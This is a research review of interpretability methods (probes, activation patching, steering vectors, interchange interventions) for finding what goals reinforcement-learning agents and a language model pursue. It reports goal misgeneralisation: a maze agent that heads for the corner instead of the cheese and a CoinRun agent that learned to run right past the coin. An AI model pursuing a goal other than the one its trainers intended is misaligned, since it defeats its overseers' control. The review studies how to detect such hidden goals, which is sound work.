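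A probe measures usable information, meaning how much a probe of its kind can extract. Computation on the picture can't add information about the cheese that the picture lacked, so if probes measured mutual information, no layer could score higher than the raw input. But the mouse's position was much easier to decode from later layers than from the input.

For example, suppose that one number in the input is +1 if the cheese is in the right half of the maze and −1 if it is in the left half, and that another number does the same for the mouse. A linear probe predicting from these numbers whether the cheese and mouse are in the same half can get at most three of the four combinations right, even though the two numbers determine the answer. If a later layer multiplies the numbers, a linear probe on the product is always right. The product contains less information than the input, since it doesn't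 reveal which half the cheese is in, but the answer is easier to read from it.

A score well above those for the raw input and the untrained network is therefore a sign that training has made a fact easier to use. The network probably uses that fact for something, but not necessarily as a target.

### Cheese, gem and corner

The researchers compared three maze networks of the same design. Two came from Langosco and colleagues, who had rewarded both for reaching the cheese. The cheese network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top 15×15 squares, which cover all of the smaller mazes and 36 per cent of the largest (25×25) ones. The top-right network trained with the cheese always in the corner square. The third network had random weights. None of them was the 5×5 mouse that Mini and colleagues studied.

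The researchers predicted that the position of the cheese would be easier to decode from the later layers of the cheese network than from those of the top-right and random networks, which don't need it to choose their actions. The results agreed, with higher scores for the cheese network in the middle and later layers.

In a second experiment, they added a red gem to the mazes and probed the cheese network for the positions of the gem, the cheese and the mouse. The cheese and the mouse were easy to decode from the middle and later layers, but the gem was not. This doesn't seem to be because the gem is harder to detect in the input. Probes on the input layer did score lower for the gem than for the cheese, but they scored lowest for the mouse, which was still easy to decode from later layers. The gem was about as easy to decode from the cheese network as from the random one, so training doesn't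 seem to have made its position any more usable.

The researchers used this to build a simple detection method. They list objects that the network might be seeking, let the network take one action in each of 1,500 mazes, and train a probe for each object on the recorded activations. The object whose probe scores highest is the predicted target. With cheese and gem on the list, the method correctly picks cheese. The list has to leave out the mouse because its position is also easy to decode, even though the network isn't seeking it.

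The researchers already knew how the trained networks behaved, so these experiments calibrate the method rather than test it blind. In a blind test, another team would train the networks and keep the details secret until the probing team had given its answer. The researchers planned to run such tests, known as auditing games, if their methods became more promising, but they report none and describe their experiments as initial exploration. They also used only one network of each kind, so the experiments don't measure how much the scores vary between networks with the same goal.

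The two trained networks also differ in the mazes they trained on. The top-right network never saw cheese outside the corner, so its low scores might reflect those mazes rather than what it was seeking. Separating these explanations would require a network that had seen cheese everywhere and still headed for the corner, perhaps because it was rewarded for getting there.

The method also fails for the corner itself. The researchers trained probes to predict the location of the top right of the maze, and the probes succeeded on all the networks, including the random one. So no score for the corner could support "reach the corner", though a poor score for cheese might count against "reach the cheese". The method can't distinguish seeking from avoiding either, because a mouse that fled from cheese would need to know the cheese's position just as much as one that chased it.

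These failures all occur because a probe can only predict something that varies between inputs. The position of the cheese varies from maze to maze, but if the mouse is seeking cheese, that goal is the same in every maze and may be stored only in the weights. The researchers expected such fixed information to be harder to detect. They also had no way to locate the part of the network that selects actions, so they assumed it was in the later layers. The probes tested only whether the information was present, not whether the network used it.

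For the same reason, training a probe to locate the cheese requires pictures with the cheese in different places. If it is always in the corner, every label is the same and the training can't work. But a researcher who has such varied pictures could usually run the mouse in those mazes instead. Probing is more useful when letting the agent act would be slow or dangerous, because the researcher can probe the agent before it acts.

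### When the raw input does as well

*Searching for Goals* describes an agent whose current goal was not known in advance. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million weights. Linear probes on its activations very accurately predicted a list of goals that it might be pursuing at the time. But probes on the raw observations were also very accurate, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often show what it should do next. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

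The post concludes that the agent does not represent these goals linearly, but the probes alone don't establish this. If a probe on the raw input is already nearly perfect, a probe on the activations can hardly do better, whether or not the agent represents its goal. The comparison would be more informative in situations where the observation is consistent with several goals and the agent has to keep pursuing one of them.

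Even when no goal can be decoded from an agent, something in it may still determine what it pursues. The same post reports, for instance, that copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, a small fraction of the total, from a version retrained to hunt cows made the original agent hunt cows as successfully as the retrained one. The post suggests that such weights may only strengthen existing habits.

### A language model's map of a grid

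Arghal and colleagues probed OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B for a map of the whole grid. They presented grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares as text, with one token (the unit of text a model processes) per square. They prompted the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, so the intended goal was again known.

They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map of the grid. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, got about 70 per cent of squares right overall and 75.7 per cent on 11×11 grids, the size on which it did best. A linear probe got 39.1 per cent right on those grids.

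The non-linear probe found between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also marked some neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on 15×15 grids, the square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal.

Arghal and colleagues interpret the gap between the two probes as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The design of the linear probe offers a simpler explanation. For a square at $(x,y)$, its score for "goal" has the form

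$$w \cdot h + u x + v y + b$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. On a given grid, $w \cdot h$ is the same for every square, so the activations can raise or lower all the scores together but can't change which square has the highest. A linear probe of this form would rank the squares in the same order on every grid, even if the model stored the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. A fairer test would be a linear probe that predicts the coordinates directly.

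The opposite worry about the non-linear probe is that it computes part of the map itself. Arghal and colleagues report no untrained network as a comparison for the map, but they did vary the probe's size in a related experiment that decoded the model's next ten moves. If a probe were solving the grid by itself, larger probes should do better, but one with four layers was not consistently better than one with two. The two-layer probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. The map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same interval, so a probe's results depend on when the researchers record the activations.

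### A mistaken belief or a different goal

Suppose the goal square is to the right of the agent and the agent steps left. It may be seeking the goal square but be wrong about where the square is, or it may know where the square is and be seeking something else. Both explanations predict the step to the left, but if the agent is mistaken, the decoded map should place the goal square on the left. If it is seeking something else, the map can be accurate. A probe for beliefs can therefore help choose between explanations of the agent's goal, even though it doesn't measure the goal.

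Arghal and colleagues applied this reasoning to every move. They took the most likely positions of the agent and goal from the decoded map and checked whether the model's move was among the best ones on that map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the model's failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

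That conclusion is plausible, but other figures from the study weaken it. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, and on average about 87 per cent of them were optimal on the real grid. On 15×15 grids, 60.1 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, and 61.1 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. If the map matched the model's internal representation of the grid, it should have predicted the moves better than the real grid did. Some of the map's errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

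Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing only the most likely square discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, more moves were optimal on the decoded map than on the real grid. But every extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so this would happen to some extent even with a poor map.

Chance may also account for part of the 57.9 per cent. On a grid without walls, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally from the agent, so a wrong move will often be right on a map that puts the goal elsewhere. In a maze without loops, only one move is ever optimal. The map explained 88.4 per cent of wrong moves on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes without loops, as one would expect if chance played a part. Repeating the calculation with the decoded positions shuffled between grids would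 show how many wrong moves a map explains by accident.

Some of the model's other behaviour in the study looks more like a second goal. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Decoding the model's map at those moves would be a good test of whether the key is a second goal. If the map has the goal square in the right place, a mistake about the square's location wouldn't explain why the model walks towards the key.

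Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the decoded map by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and kept only pairs that the model handled correctly. They copied activations between the two runs at one of three layers, trying both the grid tokens and the points just before and after the reasoning, where they had trained their probes. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 attempts.

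Copying the activations at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. The change at the grid tokens is not very surprising, because replacing every layer's activations there is close to giving the model the other grid as input. The probe can read a map from the activations just before the model begins to reason, but the model may not depend on that map, since it can still attend to the grid in its prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the map is part of a goal representation.

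### Value estimates as evidence

Some agents produce a value estimate, which looks closer to a goal than any map does. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the value of the current state under the agent's current policy. Returns are noisy because a good move can precede a bad result, and *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* describes value estimates as essential for reducing this noise during training. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

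Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that the critic minimises:

$$\ell_V = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{o_t \in B} \left(\hat{V}(o_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2$$

Here $B$ is a batch of observations, $\hat{V}(o_t)$ is the critic's estimate for observation $o_t$, and $\hat{V}_t$ is a target calculated from the rewards and earlier estimates. If every reward doubles, so do the targets and a well-trained critic's estimates. Potential shaping also changes the estimates, as in the corridor. A critic's estimates can therefore distinguish between objectives that predict the same behaviour in every maze.

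In these cases, the critic reveals the reward used in training, which may not be the actor's objective. Researchers usually know that reward already, so the critic would be most useful for a network whose training records are missing.

A critic is less helpful for distinguishing "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner". If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the critic's targets are the same under both descriptions, so its training is as ambiguous as the actor's. Researchers can check the critic's value estimates on images with the cheese elsewhere, but the actor may have generalised differently from the critic.

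Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in CoinRun, where the coin was always next to the far-right wall during training. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured how much each part of the image influenced the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

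The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but its actor learned to move right and its critic learned to value the wall. The critic alone would suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall from the left, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Training did not force the actor and critic to agree about what lies beyond the wall, because the agent could never get there.

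Even a perfect critic may not reveal the actor's goal. For example, suppose a mouse always walks to the top right corner but is rewarded only for cheese. If the cheese is in a dead end off the mouse's route, an accurate critic estimates a value of 0, because the mouse won't collect it. If the cheese is on the route, the estimate is nearly 10. The estimate therefore depends on where the cheese is, even though the mouse is seeking the corner.

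In many agents, the actor and critic share a network until the last few layers. To see what changes when the networks are separate, Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen games and measured the mutual information between each network's features and several facts. The table shows the change compared with a shared network.

| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
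| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became more specific to individual levels and to how the game unfolds, while the actor's became more specific to actions. Garcin and colleagues explain this with an imaginary assembly line on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor can choose perfectly without computing any value, because it only needs to tell good parts from defective ones. The critic has to predict the total reward until the end of the episode, which also depends on how many parts are still to come.

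In practice, the actors did carry information about value, and more of it with separate networks than with a shared one. This doesn't show that they compare values when choosing an action. In a maze, value depends on the distance to the cheese, and an actor might track distance for other reasons. The same problem arises with language models, which usually have no critic. Arghal and colleagues could decode the distance to the goal from GPT-OSS-20B with an average error of about three steps, and in their grids this distance determines the optimal value.

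In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues (2024) looked for a value estimate inside the actor without using labels. Their agents played Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a position's value for one player should be the negative of its value for the other. They trained a probe to output opposite values for the two players' views of the same moment, and added a loss term to keep it from always outputting 0.

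The probe found something like value in the late layers of the critic. In the actor, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both of these reverse when the players swap places, so they meet the same condition as value. A probe trained with labels could predict value from the actor's activations, but the labels were the critic's own estimates, which stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent. Dumas and colleagues call the work an initial exploration and did not measure how closely their probes matched either the critic's estimates or the true returns. They also didn't test whether changing the activations that the labelled probe relied on would change how the actor played.

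## Editing a goal representation and watching what the agent does

Probes find the position of the cheese in the mouse's network. To test whether the mouse uses this information, researchers can change the activations that seem to encode it and see whether the mouse changes course. Mini and colleagues did this with the 5×5 mouse, and to their knowledge they were the first to locate goal representations inside a trained policy network.

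Behaviour in new mazes had already distinguished the two objectives before anyone read the network's internals. Langosco and colleagues had moved the cheese and watched where the mouse went, and Mini and colleagues chose this network because its mouse sometimes went to the corner instead. Their study records how edits affect an agent whose behaviour researchers can check by other means, and was not an attempt to tell the two objectives apart.

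### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers examined a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. They moved the cheese around a maze and picked out, by eye, 11 channels whose high values followed it. Channel 55, for example, is positive near the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

They then tested these channels by resampling, a form of activation patching that copies in activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, swapping activations between mazes with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls are very different. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if its cheese had moved to that position.

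In 200 mazes, the researchers looked at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry other information about the maze. The 40 per cent is harder to judge, because moving the cheese should often leave the action unchanged. The new position may be along the same path as the old one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway.

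A second measurement was less favourable. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square and repeated the test with 11 randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as predicted. But a swap with the cheese in the same place still had 70 per cent of the effect of a random swap, when it should have had almost none. Mini and colleagues concede that these results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They point out that many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares. The clearer result at the decision square fits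 this explanation, though it doesn't account for the 0.88 per cent.

### Redirecting the mouse with one number

The researchers also edited channel 55 by hand. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit didn't always work, and they couldn't steer the mouse to some parts of some mazes.

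To measure the effect, they calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight from its starting square to a target square. If the shortest path has $t$ steps and the policy gives probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the correct action at each, the normalised path probability is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This is a typical probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds with each step, so the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3 per cent of the time at 0.647 and 2.6 per cent of the time at 0.695.

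Neither average measures the effect of the edit alone, because the mouse would have headed for some of the target squares anyway. So the researchers also compared the edited mouse with the unedited one. Editing seven of the channels raised the path probability both for targets near the path to the top right and for those farther away from it, but the farther targets remained harder to reach.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits besides the ones they found. So if editing the known channels doesn't redirect a mouse, the mouse may still be seeking cheese through circuits that nobody has identified.

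### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The cheese vector is the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese. Write $h(m, c, x)$ for the activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and $x_0$ for the starting square. Then

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(m, c, x_0) - h(m, \varnothing, x_0)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese. As the mouse walks through the maze, the researchers replace the activations $h$ at every step with $h + \alpha v_{\text{cheese}}$. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Turner, a member of the team, explains the calculation with a layer of only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1).

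On the starting square, subtracting the vector produces exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is guaranteed. Only other squares test the vector, because the activations there also depend on the mouse's new position. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

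Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. Turner tried the method on the other maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked for all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the network with a 2×2 training region was ambiguous. In the fixed-corner mouse, the method had nothing to remove because the cheese never affected its decisions.

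To make the top-right vector, Turner took a maze where the highest square the mouse could reach on the right was some way below the corner of the picture, and made a copy with a corridor leading up to the corner. The vector is the activations for the copy minus those for the original, with the mouse on the starting square in both. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, even in mazes where the mouse had previously stopped short of the corner. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there, and Turner could not explain why. In one maze, adding half the vector had a weak effect, and adding 20 times the vector pushed the mouse down and to the left. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

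The "top-right vector" comes from a change in the walls, so it might represent an open corridor in a certain part of the picture rather than the instruction its name suggests, to go to the top right. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse walked competently to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes fill only part of the picture, so the top right of a small maze may lie near the middle of a large one. This result would fit a vector that represents a location. In another pair of mazes, however, the effect looked more like "go up and then right".

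### Scoring an edit against a proposed algorithm

These experiments show that edits change behaviour, but they don't give a single score for how well an explanation predicts the changes. Interchange intervention accuracy is such a score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, compare a network with a simple algorithm that it might be carrying out. They choose activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on a base input $b$, but with those activations copied from its run on a source input $s$. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. Over a set $P$ of input pairs, the accuracy is the share that agree:

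$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{s}(b) = A_{s}(b)\right]$$

Here $N_s(b)$ is the network's output after the swap, $A_s(b)$ is the algorithm's, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls $A_s(b)$ the counterfactual label.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1. The network should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for every input. Suppose a researcher proposes that $h_1$ holds $p$ and $h_2$ holds $q$. Take $p=0, q=1$ as the base and $p=1, q=1$ as the source. Copying $p$ from the source into the proposed algorithm makes both inputs 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source into the network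 gives a sum of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network outputs "false".

This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source on which swapping $h_1$ fails, so the accuracy is 94 per cent even though $h_1$ mixes the two inputs. Most pairs are easy, because the expected answer is "false" in 12 of the 16. Rotating the two activations by 20 degrees makes one new coordinate equal to $p$ and the other equal to $q$, which raises the accuracy to 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds such rotations by training.

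The 40 per cent that Mini and colleagues report counts every change in the mouse's most likely action, including changes in the wrong direction, but does not count cases where the mouse correctly stays on course. It is therefore not an interchange intervention accuracy.

To calculate the accuracy for the mouse, researchers would first have to write down an algorithm, such as "go to the cheese" or "go to the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise go to the corner". If they swap in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the first algorithm predicts that the mouse will head for that distant position, and the second predicts that it will head for the corner. Mini and colleagues show mazes in which the mouse ignored a distant swapped-in position and usually went to the top right instead. Those swaps count in favour of the second algorithm. A swap can help researchers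 choose between the algorithms only if the two predict different actions, just as a maze can help them choose between two objectives only if it is a distinguishing level.

### A belief about the cheese or a pull towards it

Mini and colleagues first described these experiments in a blog post, and a commenter there raised the main objection, which is that channel 55 could encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is rather than part of its motivation to seek cheese. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief but not its desire, and channel 55 does change when the cheese moves.

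One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a location in the maze, one that tracks the cheese when there is any. On this view, every motivation is made of simpler steps, none of which looks like a motivation on its own. The commenter accepted that but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent, because the effect of a false belief depends on the plans the agent builds on it. The researcher agreed.

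The two readings predict different results for some edits. If the channels hold a belief about where the cheese is, something later in the network determines whether the mouse goes there. If they hold a pull, a high value attracts the mouse to a place directly.

| Edit | Prediction if the channels hold a belief | Prediction if they hold a pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark an empty spot near the corner | The mouse goes there | The mouse goes there | It usually does |
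| Mark a spot far from the corner | The mouse ignores it as often as it ignores real cheese there | The mouse goes there | It often ignores the spot |
| Add the cheese vector when cheese is already visible | Little change | A stronger attraction | No change |
| Mark an empty spot in a mouse trained to avoid cheese when the maze has a red border | The mouse moves away | The mouse moves towards it | Not part of the study |

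The best-known result, in the first row, doesn't favour either reading. The second and third rows favour a belief, but only weakly, because a pull could also explain them. A pull towards a distant spot might exist but be weaker than the pull towards the corner, and adding the cheese vector might do nothing because the pull was already at its maximum.

The last row describes a cleaner test. Researchers would train a new mouse with a reward for reaching cheese in green-bordered mazes and a penalty for reaching it in red-bordered ones. The mouse would need the cheese's position in both, to approach it in green-bordered mazes and avoid it in red-bordered ones. Marking a spot in a red-bordered maze should then repel the mouse if the edit changes its belief about where the cheese is, and attract it if the edit creates a pull toward that spot.

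In the existing network, researchers could look for a complementary edit that changes whether the mouse pursues cheese but not where it locates the cheese. After this edit, a probe should still find the cheese's correct position, and the edit should work wherever the cheese is. The cheese vector doesn't meet the second requirement, because it stops working when the cheese is more than about two squares from its original position. It is therefore more likely to remove the information that cheese is at that location than the goal of reaching cheese.

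The channels can still count as a goal representation, though a mouse that fled from cheese would have them too. This mouse approaches the marked spot, which shows that it seeks cheese, but researchers can learn that more directly by moving the real cheese. If the edits only change beliefs, their advantage is that they let researchers simulate situations too dangerous or expensive to set up.

### When no single objective fits

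The maze largely determines which target the mouse pursues. Three distances together predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, and the distance from the cheese to the corner is the most useful of them. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent, not far above the 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Dropping either of the other two lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues also checked 12 other networks, trained with cheese regions from 3×3 to 15×15. In all of them, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese the further the cheese was from the corner.

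This makes it harder to search for one true objective. In this network, the cheese vector and the top-right vector both affect what the mouse does, and they still work when applied together. Evidence for "seek cheese" would count against "seek the corner" if these were the only candidates and exactly one were correct, but here both have support. A researcher who tested only one vector would find something real about what the mouse seeks but miss the other objective.

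A single reward function could give points for reaching both the cheese and the corner. An agent that planned optimally for it would compare the number of steps to each, since discounting depends on steps. The mouse also responds to its straight-line distance from the cheese, which doesn't affect when it would arrive. The reward function therefore wouldn't fully describe the mouse's behaviour without an account of how its choices depart from optimal planning.

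Another analysis of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, suggests how it selects a move. Many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to one of the four directions. When the cheese is in the 5×5 training region, the direction they indicate leads to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often indicate the way to the top right instead. Parts of the network add weight to one step or the other, and the mouse takes the step with the larger total. If this is correct, the network may never choose between objectives, since its behaviour could be the sum of many small contributions. A comment on the post connects this to shard theory, which holds that training produces many motivational circuits, each active in certain contexts, rather than one overall goal.

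A researcher could then ask in which mazes each objective is the right description. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to do this with interchange interventions. It calls two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the proposed algorithm, swapping activations between them in either direction has the effect the algorithm predicts. It looks for regions of the input space where the algorithm holds without exception. For the mouse, a researcher might find that "go to the cheese" always holds when the cheese is within some distance of the corner but fails when it is farther away, a boundary that an average over all mazes would hide.

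### An agent that collects keys

Later researchers studied an agent with more than two targets. They trained a smaller network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem.

The first evidence here also came from behaviour. The researchers built a level shaped like a cross, with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. "Reach the gem as fast as possible" and "collect the objects in order" predict the same route when locks block the way, but the second fits the agent's behaviour much better when there are no locks.

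The same channels in the network responded to all four objects, at different average levels, and the researchers found no separate channels for each object. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer worked much better than using steering vectors for particular objects, the kind Mini and colleagues had used. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go for the green key first in 94 per cent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52 per cent.

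The researchers link this to progress through the game. The activations start out strongly negative and rise each time the agent collects an object, so adding a constant makes them resemble activations from later in the game, when the agent has a different target. On this account, the edit gives the agent something like a false belief that it already has the blue key. The account doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key, and the researchers say they are uncertain about this.

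The negative values lie along the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the researchers set them to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went into the fourth, and shuffling the objects between the arms made no difference. This edit acts on places rather than particular objects, so it looks more like a change in what attracts the agent than the constant does. But it could also be making the agent believe that nothing is left to collect in those arms.

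Zero is within the normal range of these activations, but most successful single-channel edits needed values outside the range that covers 99.9 per cent of normal activations. The researchers warn that such edits may exploit structure in the weights that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

### Edits that succeed for the wrong reason

Work on language models shows how this can happen. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study swaps along a single direction in a layer's activations. To copy the value along a direction $v$ of length 1 from input $A$ into input $B$, a researcher computes

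$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Everything orthogonal to $v$ stays the same. If the output changes as though some variable had its value from $A$, this suggests, but does not prove, that the network stores that variable along $v$.

Their example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three activations, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal passes through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had replaced the signal, but $h_3$ is still 1. The patch has instead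 used the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, which the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model's task is to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. The model relies on which name came first, so they used distributed alignment search to find a direction for that information. They searched in a component that earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream, the main pathway between layers. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent means no preference was left.

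| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole minor component | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that component | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction in the minor component had a much larger effect than swapping the whole component, but most of that effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

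Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to $h_3$, which everyone agrees is a sound choice in the copying network. Copying 5 into 1 along $h_3$ gives 5, but without the disconnected part of that direction the result is only 1.8, so the test would reject the right answer too. They also count a flip rate of 4.2 per cent as finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They object to measuring preference because a fall in confidence from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent counts as a reduction of about half, even though the answer stays the same.

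Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three contributions of this size would be enough to flip the answer. They also accept that, in the copying network, the direction that counts as real depends on the choice of coordinates, but they say this freedom is missing in a real language model, where the same change of coordinates would mix activations from different components. The objection to the test seems sound. Still, the whole-component result is hard to dismiss, because a direction that has an effect only when the rest of the component stays fixed is a poor guide to what the component normally does.

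Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) find in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common kinds of edit produce activations unlike any that the network produces by itself. This can be harmless if later layers don't respond to the difference, but it is harmful if the edit activates hidden pathways, because the output may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Whether an edit is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. An edit may be good enough to show that a layer can influence the output, but not how the network normally computes it.

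The maze experiments carry some of this risk. After a resampling swap, 11 channels represent the cheese in one part of the maze while the other 117 still come from a picture with the cheese elsewhere, which no real maze would produce. The single edit to +5.5 carries more risk, because the researchers chose that value for its effect. But they picked the channels by looking at them, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change the output.

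The best way to check whether the edit used the network's ordinary pathways is to put real cheese on the marked square and compare the mouse's route with the one it took after the edit. This check requires a maze in which seeking the cheese and seeking the corner lead to different routes. If two objectives predict the same behaviour in every maze that researchers can build, they can't make this comparison and would have to judge from the network's internals alone.

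## Planning circuits in Sokoban agents

Mini and colleagues found channels that redirect the mouse, but not the steps the maze network uses to turn the cheese's position into a route. Other researchers have described such steps in much more detail for networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, so these networks are a good test of whether a well-understood circuit can reveal what an agent's reward consists of when its behaviour can't.

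### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area.

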